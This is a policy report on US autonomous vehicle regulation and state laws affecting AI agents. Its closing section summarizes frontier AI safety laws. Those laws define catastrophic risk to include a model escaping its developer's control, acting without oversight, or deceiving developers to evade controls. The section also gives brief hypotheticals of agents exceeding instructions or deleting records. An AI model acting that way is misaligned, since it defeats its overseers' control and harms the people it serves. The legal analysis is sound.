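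The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the sensors, the backup systems, the conditions the vehicle can handle and how it responds to a potential crash. Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases. NHTSA could request one and investigate, but the bill does not require NHTSA's approval before sale. The bill is therefore closer to Arizona's written assurances than to California's sequence of permits, although it requires far more evidence than Arizona does.

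### What companies get in exchange

The 2026 bill would bar federal standards from requiring a steering wheel or pedals in a vehicle that only a computer drives, as long as passengers can order it to stop safely and can then get out. Relief from design standards would therefore no longer depend on a higher cap. The bill would also let NHTSA authorize paid service during testing, with limits on the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue to keep testing from becoming deployment.

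This matters most to companies with unusual vehicles. NHTSA granted Zoox its exemption on July 30, 2026. Eno reports that the exemption covers 2,500 vehicles for two years, under enhanced oversight. That is enough to start a business, but Waymo already runs more vehicles than that.

Tesla did not go through the same process before putting its Cybercabs on the road in Austin. NHTSA was investigating those deployments by September 11, according to Techdirt. It quotes Ann Carlson, a former head of the agency, as saying the investigation suggests NHTSA is "super frustrated with Tesla". A Texas authorization doesn't protect a company from such an investigation, because a state cannot waive a federal design standard. If the bill became law, a missing steering wheel would no longer be grounds for this kind of dispute.

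### Why it stalled

Tesla and Honda supported the 2026 bill, but the full committee did not advance it. On May 21, the committee approved a separate vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (Infrastructure Report Card, *House Advances BUILD America 250 Surface Transportation Bill*). That bill contained no major AV provisions because the two parties on the committee had not agreed on them (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). That summer, the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill covering cars and trucks.

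In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers helped stop the 2018 bill, and they have a financial interest in claims against human drivers. They also have a reasonable argument, since suits for damages matter more when no agency approves a vehicle beforehand. Eno's broader explanation of the 2026 delay is that neither party has settled its position on jobs or preemption, and that members facing a November election had little to gain from a vote.

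Still, more experience with autonomous vehicles has not produced more agreement in Congress about who should regulate them. The committee was unanimous in 2017, when driverless taxis were mostly a promise. In 2026, with robotaxis in a dozen cities, the subcommittee split almost evenly.

### Trucks in the highway bill

Legislation on autonomous trucks, which the 2017 bills had left out, got further in 2026. The BUILD America 250 Act, which would put $580 billion into roads, bridges and transit over five years, cleared the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee on May 22 by 62 votes to 2. The title of Peters and colleagues' article is premature, because the full House had not voted.

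The AV provisions cover commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and vehicles that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. They don't cover most robotaxis. The Department of Transportation would have two years to issue a safety standard, and manufacturers would certify that they meet it. Their safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This test is more definite than "unreasonable risk" in the bill for cars, although a company would still have to decide which human drivers to compare its truck with.

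Several provisions respond to worries about labour and liability:

- A human would have to be on board any vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children.
- Remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers would have to be in the United States.
- The manufacturer of a driverless truck would normally take on the driver's legal duties on the road.
- A grant programme would help to train drivers and mechanics, and unions would have seats on a committee advising on further rules.

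The bill would also settle a long dispute for truck companies over how a driverless truck should warn other drivers when it breaks down. Federal rules require a driver to put warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, which is impossible if nobody is on board. The bill would allow flashing beacons on the cab instead.

### How a stricter state rule would fall

The bill extends an existing federal power, in section 31141 of title 49, to cover state laws on autonomous trucks, but it does not directly cancel any of them. That section lets the Department of Transportation override a state truck safety rule that adds to or is stricter than a federal regulation, if the rule also has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal regulation, or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

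Suppose Colorado passed a law requiring a driver in every autonomous truck. The law would take effect, and a trucking company could not use section 31141 to challenge it in court. To stop Colorado from enforcing it under that section, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the department's trucking agency, would have to open a proceeding, compare the law with a federal regulation and decide that one of the three conditions applied. Colorado could then contest the decision in court.

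The agency has rarely used this power. In its best-known attempt, in 2018, it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision, partly because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Sidley points out that this deference has since ended, so the agency would find such a decision harder to defend today. It could still use the power much more often than it has.

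The bill's supporters describe it as stronger than this. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026) presents the provisions as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. That fits Fong's earlier proposal, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), whose stated purpose was to clarify that federal law preempts such requirements. The committee's bill, however, affects those laws only through a decision by the agency, and both law firms describe its effect as an extension of existing preemption.

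Some truck drivers still objected. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reports one driver's appeal to keep humans in the cab. The 62 to 2 vote is weak evidence of support for the AV provisions, since members were voting on five years of road funding. But narrow preemption, combined with concessions to workers, did not prevent a bipartisan deal, while the broader bill for cars passed its subcommittee by a single vote.

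### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The highway bill has not become law and will almost certainly expire when this Congress ends in early January. The previous highway law was due to lapse on September 30. In June, two leading senators blamed the slow progress on the number of committees that share the subject (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). In July, House committee chairman Sam Graves postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026).

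Congress then extended the old law to December 11. The House passed the extension 370 to 48 and the Senate passed it 90 to 6 (APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026)). After Democrats won the House in November, Davis noted in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) that the full House had never debated the bill and had fewer than 20 working days left.

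Rick Larsen, the Democrat who will chair the committee from January, wants to start from this bill when drafting a new one. On December 3 he told transit officials that Congress was preparing another extension, this time for a year, and that he hoped the House would consider a new bill by July 2027 (Wood (2026), in *APTA Members Prepare for New Congressional Landscape at Winter Legislative Meeting*). The truck provisions may therefore return, but a committee with many new members will have to approve them again.

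### States overrule their cities

Texas barred its cities from regulating AVs in a single legislative session, while Congress has not managed to pass a similar bar on the states. SB 2205, passed in 2017, made state law the only law on operating AVs in Texas. It banned cities and state agencies from imposing any "franchise or other regulation", so Austin, Dallas and Houston could not require permits, cap fleets or keep AVs off particular streets.

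The legislature would have remembered a recent dispute in Austin, which Uber and Lyft left in 2016 after voters kept a fingerprinting requirement for drivers. In its 2017 session, the legislature passed the AV law and also replaced local ride-hailing rules with statewide ones. Tennessee had already prohibited local governments from banning AVs in 2015, and Nevada, North Carolina and Florida also restricted local regulation of AVs.

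These laws make practical sense because a robotaxi may cross several city limits in an hour, and a company that needed a different permit in each suburb would struggle to run a service at all. But they also prevent the government closest to a problem from acting on it. When a stalled car blocks a fire engine, the city's firefighters have to deal with it, but only the state can change the conditions under which the car operates.

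California's cities also have little control over autonomous vehicles, but for a different reason. The state's traffic code leaves them little room for rules of their own, and the DMV and CPUC issue the permits. San Francisco therefore had to argue its case before state regulators. In August 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, despite the fire department's records of robotaxis interfering with its work. The city asked the CPUC to reconsider, then sued in December. A 2024 bill to give California cities more control passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly.

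San Francisco did not get the power to regulate autonomous vehicles, but the California DMV's 2026 deadlines for answering emergency workers and clearing emergency zones address problems the city had complained about. Texas law kept Austin from regulating the vehicles, so the city published a record of incidents and worked with the companies on training for emergency crews. Texas then required companies to file emergency response plans with the state.

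Cities have more freedom to regulate AVs where the state has not reserved that power for itself. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every AV. Complaints from cities have also begun to reach the federal government directly. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how AVs interact with emergency workers, and the agency wrote to companies that summer urging them to improve.

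### What a national law would now have to displace

States did not wait to see whether Congress would preempt their autonomous vehicle laws. While the 2017 and 2018 bills were before Congress, Arizona set conditions for driverless cars and California began issuing driverless permits. California tightened its rules again in April 2026, two months after the subcommittee vote. Federal coercion works on states when the threat is credible, as it was when Congress tied highway money to the drinking age, but by 2026 state legislators had watched federal AV bills fail for nine years.

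The delay also changed what a federal statute would have to do. In 2017 twenty states had AV laws, many of them only about testing, and Congress could still have written the main rules. By July 2026 at least 26 states allowed deployment. Companies had obtained permits, insured fleets and trained police under state law, and state agencies had staff to supervise them. A national law now has to specify which of these arrangements remain in place, and any choice will meet opposition.

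A federal rule against bans would change fairly little in states that already allow driverless cars. It would matter most in states such as New York and Massachusetts, which the companies want to enter and where drivers have organized against them, and in California, which would stop receiving some crash reports. So the strongest resistance would come from states with many House seats, most of them under Democratic control.

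NHTSA is meanwhile seeking some uniformity without a new statute. On July 30 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards for AVs, which it hopes will inform a single national standard. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the consortium should not replace binding rules. The consortium's standards may influence what states require, but they cannot preempt state law unless NHTSA adopts them as a federal safety standard or Congress acts.

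## What differing state rules did for road safety

States have set their own safety rules for fifteen years because there is no national standard for how well an AV must drive. These differing rules could have saved lives, because a strict state can stop dangerous cars and other states can learn from what it finds. They could also have led to more deaths if careless companies went to states that didn't check on them, or if strict states kept out cars that crash less than people do. Three times, in 2018, 2023 and 2026, a state had to decide what to do about a company whose cars had put people in danger.

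### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and it had a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot write rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

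The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, it could no longer avoid hitting her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

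Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked the video it recorded of its operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" as contributing factors.

Arizona could suspend a company's tests but had little information on which to base that decision. A company that tested with an operator on board did not have to file an application or the written statement that the governor's March 1 order required for driverless cars. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but in one the operator had to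 take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from AV companies.

The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Arizona's rules stayed the same. When the NTSB published its findings in November 2019, any other company could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review each application before the state issued a permit. It also asked the association of state DMV heads to encourage other states to do the same.

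Pennsylvania changed more than Arizona did after the Tempe crash. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh, where the state had no guidance for AV tests. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and the officials who wrote it told NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced them, which makes this one of the clearest cases in AV law of a state learning from another state's failure. To test above 25 miles per hour, a company needed either two operators or one with enhanced training. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked every one of them for more information before approving it. Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, and in Pennsylvania it had a permit, put two operators in each car and kept to 25 miles per hour.

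California's stricter rules might not have saved Herzberg. They required trained operators who actively monitored the car, and they required public reports of crashes and disengagements, so officials would have known more about Uber's cars. But none of the conditions that the NTSB lists for California required a second operator or working automatic brakes, and Uber already had a California permit. The reports also might not have revealed that an operator was watching television.

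### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, seriously injuring her. The engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying put. The firm also found that the software had failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane (Cruise).

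Cruise employees met the California DMV the next morning. According to the DMV's order of suspension (California DMV, 2023), the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment.

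Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat kinder account. In a report filed by Cruise (2024), the firm found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials, and that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. It could not determine which video the DMV saw. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those in the meetings chose to let the video "speak for itself". The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead regulators, but it did not interview any of them. Smith (2024) also notes, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, that the firm's clients included General Motors and that its report covers none of the carmaker's internal discussions.

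California's permit system let the DMV suspend Cruise immediately, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed the suspension. The DMV could act on the company's silence as well as the car's behaviour, because its rules made misrepresenting safety information a ground for suspension (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). If the same crash had happened in Austin, the Texas DMV would have had no permit to suspend.

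But the DMV took 22 days to act, and it did not have the full video for the first 11, which limited how quickly California could use its powers. The state had also let Cruise expand before the crash, despite San Francisco's request that safety requirements come first (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023)).

The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, but the company stopped all its AV driving nationwide, including those tests. Other states therefore had no Cruise cars left to restrict. Cruise recalled its software in November. Arizona kept its self-certification. Texas created its authorization requirement in 2025, but reportedly because robotaxis had blocked emergency crews.

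Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise over its crash reporting to NHTSA. Cruise's written crash report left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission, although NHTSA had received the full video on October 3. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

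### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones 13 times in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas. Waymo stopped using freeways, then recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles to change their software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Freeway trips resumed in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

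The fix did not work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

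Waymo says neither of the November incidents involving construction zones and patrol cars caused a collision or an injury. The DMV therefore acted on near misses, within a week, and restricted Waymo only on the roads where the problem had appeared, so Waymo still carries passengers on city streets. Texas would probably have responded more slowly, because its DMV must first give a company a reasonable period to fix a dangerous vehicle.

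California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The order has therefore made road workers in Arizona, Florida and Texas safer from this fault. Those states may still change their own rules, but the order is less than a month old and most legislatures do not meet again until January.

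| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that acted | Arizona | California | California |
| Approval needed beforehand | None with an operator on board | State permits | State permits |
| Time from event to order | 8 days | 22 days | 5 days after the second incident |
| What the order stopped | All Uber's AV tests in the state | Driverless cars | Driverless cars on freeways |
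| What the company did elsewhere | Stopped tests on public roads until December | Stopped all AV driving | Stopped using freeways |
| Rule changes in other states | Pennsylvania's testing guidance | Texas's 2025 authorization, for other reported reasons | Too early to tell |

In all three cases, the company also halted operations outside the state that acted. A company whose cars share software has good reason to do this, since a fault found in San Francisco is likely to exist in Phoenix too. One state's suspension can therefore protect people in other states without those states passing a law.

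### What gets counted

Judging the rules by their results requires data on crashes and on miles driven. The main public records each leave out something important.

| Record | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's disengagement reports, until 2026 | How often test cars gave up control or a test driver took over | Cars deployed to the public |
| California's collision reports | Crashes of test cars, and since 2026 of deployed cars too | Other states |
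| NHTSA's crash reports, since 2021 | Crashes nationwide | Miles driven, and dangerous incidents without a crash |
| California's notices of noncompliance, new in 2026 | Traffic violations by AVs | Violations that no officer sees |

Disengagements were a poor measure of safety, and reporting them could encourage risky testing. A company could report fewer by letting its system keep driving in situations it handled badly, while a cautious company that switched its system off at the first sign of trouble would look worse. The NTSB repeated this criticism in its report on the Tempe crash, seven years before California dropped the disengagement reports.

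NHTSA collects crash reports under an order it issued in June 2021, which covers both AVs and driver-assistance systems. At first companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days and stopped requiring reports of AV crashes that cause only minor property damage, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. AV companies reported 927 crashes in a recent 12-month period, according to the California State Assembly. That total is a poor measure of safety on its own, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and would rise if the companies drove more.

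Another weakness is that NHTSA relies on companies to describe their own crashes, as Cruise's false report showed. Investigators found what Cruise had left out because they also had the video, but they would struggle to check hundreds of reports a year as closely.

California's new notices, which KGO-TV's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) calls citations, add information from the police, who are outside the company. The notices could reveal dangerous driving before it hurts anyone. Neither of Waymo's freeway incidents in November would appear in a crash database, but patrol officers on Interstate 280 saw one of them. But the number of notices will also depend on how many officers are watching and how strict they are.

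### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety figures of any AV company. In September 2026 it reported that its cars had driven over 271 million driverless miles through June and had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). Those figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo, or about 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

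The reduction was larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

The human figure is an estimate of what would have happened if people had driven the same routes, so the result depends on how well Waymo matched its comparison drivers to those routes. City streets have more crashes per mile than rural highways, so a careless comparison could make a robotaxi look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

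An outside analysis also favours Waymo. In July 2026 IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Over the roughly 50 million miles analysed, that is about 64 crashes, compared with the 203 expected of human drivers. The analysis counted reported crashes with or without injuries, which may be why its percentage is lower than Waymo's.

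Hughes (2026) was more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, because data on AV crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes involving human drivers. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact percentage, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of three to one, especially when Waymo's own analysis found an even wider gap for injury crashes.

In November the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, even though it had Waymo's 82 percent figure available. The ban and Waymo's figures can both be right, because a good average can include a specific danger. Most of Waymo's cars had been driving on city streets, where construction crews are a small share of the people they encounter.

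### Why one state's miles cannot settle the risk of death

Injury crashes are common enough to measure in a single state. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. At the rates implied by Waymo's national figures, human drivers would have had about 233 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 42, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

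Deaths are far rarer. Cruise put road deaths in the United States at more than 40,000 a year in 2024, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.7 deaths over the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California. They would have about a 48 percent chance of causing none, so a record without deaths would be weak evidence that robotaxis are safer than people.

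After n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. This is because, if the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3.

| Miles with no death | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5 million (Waymo in California, 2023 to September 2025) | 4.9 | 0.7 |
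| 250 million | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 271 million (Waymo nationwide, through June 2026) | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Even if the cars had driven all their California miles without a death, their true death rate could still be four times the human rate. They would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as the average human driver, and Waymo only recently passed that distance nationwide.

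The table shows the most favourable case, in which no one died. One death in the California miles would raise the upper bound from 4.9 to 7.7 per 100 million miles. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count a death when another driver hits a stopped robotaxi. The national rate of 1.2 includes rural roads and freeways, where robotaxis have driven relatively little, so the right human rate to compare against may well be lower.

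Comparing two states takes even more driving. If strict rules halved the death rate from 1.2 to 0.6 per 100 million miles, researchers would need nearly 4 billion miles in each state, about 14 times what Waymo had driven nationwide by June 2026, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For years, legislators won't be able to tell from death counts whether California's permits save more lives than Arizona's written statements.

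### Companies choose their states

Companies choose where to drive, so more miles alone would not show whether state rules affect safety. In 2016 Uber tested in San Francisco without a permit, and when California revoked its cars' registrations, Uber moved the cars to Arizona. If careless companies tend to prefer lightly regulated states, those states will have worse safety records even if their laws have no effect on how anyone drives.

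In an invented example, a careful company has one injury crash per million miles and a careless one has four, whichever state they drive in. Careful cars make up 90 percent of the miles in a strict state and 10 percent in a lenient one, so the strict state records 1.3 crashes per million miles and the lenient state 3.7. The rules only changed where the careless company drove, but anyone comparing the two states would conclude that strict rules prevent most crashes. The strict state's residents would be safer, but only because crashes had moved to the lenient state.

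The three episodes also show no simple link between the strictness of a state's rules and safety. The death in Tempe happened under light rules, but Waymo was testing under the same rules at the time, and its cars needed far less human intervention than Uber's, according to figures in the *New York Times*. The Cruise dragging happened in the state with the most demanding permits. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the IIHS result was less favourable in Austin. Texas law is not necessarily the cause, because Austin also has different streets and human drivers from San Francisco, and fewer Waymo cars to measure.

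Recalls and national pauses make the states even harder to compare. When California's order takes Waymo off freeways in Phoenix, Arizona's safety record improves because of California's law. A study that treated the two states as separate experiments would underestimate what California's rules achieved.

Strict rules can also do harm by keeping safer cars off the road, and crash records do not show this. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. New York's requirement for a safety driver may therefore be leading to injuries that Waymo's cars would have prevented. The number depends on whether the cars would be as safe on New York's streets, and on how many of their passengers would otherwise have taken the subway. California's permits have probably done less of this harm, since more than half of Waymo's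 cars operate there.

Researchers therefore cannot say whether the mix of state rules has reduced or increased road deaths overall. NTSB noted in 2019 that "no comprehensive studies" had examined whether state AV rules work, and the obstacles to such a study remain. A better design would follow the same company's cars before and after a state changed its rules, and compare them with its cars in states that changed nothing. Researchers could try this with injury crashes, using Texas's authorization and California's new regulations, both from spring 2026. They would need the miles driven in each state, though, and Arizona does not require companies to report them.

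## State laws that reach AI agents and how they are spreading

No state registers or tests AI agents before companies use them, but state law still applies to an agent's purchases, messages and mistakes. Some of that law is older than AI agents, and legislatures have been passing more laws that affect agents while addressing other issues.

### Contracts that no human has read

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which later drafted the uniform AV act that few states wanted, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act mainly gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones. It also covers "electronic agents", computer programs that start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no human knew about the deal or its terms.

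Suppose a vending-machine agent like the one Anthropic tested orders live fish from a wholesaler's automated sales system. The order can be a valid contract even if nobody at either company looked at it. The machine's owner will probably have to pay, because the act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The drafters mostly had simple ordering programs in mind. But they also considered that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

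The act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the seller's program gave her no chance to correct the mistake, provided she tells the seller promptly and doesn't keep the benefit. A company gets no such protection when its own agent makes a mistake, and would have to rely on ordinary contract law. The act also doesn't make clear what happens when an agent ignores its instructions. A human purchasing agent who exceeds her authority may fail to bind her employer, but it's hard to apply that rule to software treated as a tool, because a tool has no authority in the first place.

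New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Its legal position is still similar to that of other states, because a federal statute from 2000 also recognizes electronic agents in interstate commerce.

### Who answers for an agent's harm

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has also stopped companies that develop or use AI from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains that they keep their other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability. If a bookkeeping agent deletes a client's records, the bookkeeping firm can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. The client still has to prove her case, because AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

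Some states have approached the same problem by denying AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties that lets a corporation own property or sign a contract. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, some of which also declare that AI cannot be conscious. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. Tennessee's votes were 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

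The sponsors of the first bans on AI personhood mainly wanted to stop activists from winning legal rights for rivers and animals, and AI was "almost an afterthought" (AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*). In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state legislator introduced a bill to deny legal status to a long list of things, including AI, astronomical objects and the weather. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found the same list of 11 categories in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The shared list is evidence of copying, like the list of driver aids that spread from Nevada to Florida.

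More recent bills focus on AI, and sponsors cite liability as one reason for them. The sponsor of Oklahoma's ban on AI personhood gave the example of self-driving cars, warning that a company could blame a crash on the technology (Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2. Missouri's version would also prevent an AI system from being anyone's spouse (Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*).

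These bans probably change little for now. No state had treated an AI agent as a person, so anyone an agent harmed already had to sue a human or a company. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* similarly argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible. The bans matter more for the future, because they rule out giving an agent its own assets and holding it liable for its debts. Delaware, by contrast, is considering a plan for companies that AI agents would run.

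### Few statutes name AI agents

Few if any state statutes from 2026 name AI agents. In October 2025, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) listed agents among the subjects only starting to emerge in state legislation. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers five of the most active states, includes a bill from Illinois and another from Massachusetts that mention AI agents. Both would have required businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with a machine, and both failed.

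A second Massachusetts bill, which also failed, would have gone further without using the term. It would have given a conversation with a company's chatbot the same legal force as one with an employee, so a customer could have held an airline to a refund its chatbot had promised.

### A common text for frontier developers

Three states have frontier developer laws, which impose safety or transparency duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. These laws come closest to regulating what agents might do.

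California's governor vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, succeeded the next year with SB 53, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act, which used different terms and applied to a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

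The amendment, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, uses California's term "large frontier developer" and a threshold of $500 million in revenue (AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026)). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that the changes followed terms the governor's office had set. New York therefore started with its own text and moved to California's during negotiations between the governor and the legislature.

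Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026).

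| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same | Same |
| Most duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
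| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Fines | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Separate amount for repeat violations |

Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit, in which an independent third party checks whether the developer complies with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois also reserved AI regulation for the state, so Chicago can't write its own rules, much as Texas cities can't regulate AVs. The act takes effect in phases, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

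How far these duties concern agents depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. California defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain behaviour by the model. A chatbot could engage in one such behaviour, giving expert help with making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others mostly require an agent, and include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and escaping the control of the developer or user.

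The reporting duties cover agents too. A developer in California must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This matters for agents because AI companies run them on their own systems, sometimes before releasing the model.

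None of these duties applies to a business just because it uses an agent, so the shopkeeper with the vending machine has nothing to file. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk would cover a model that stole $1 billion from banks while acting without oversight, but not a shopping agent that wasted a family's savings.

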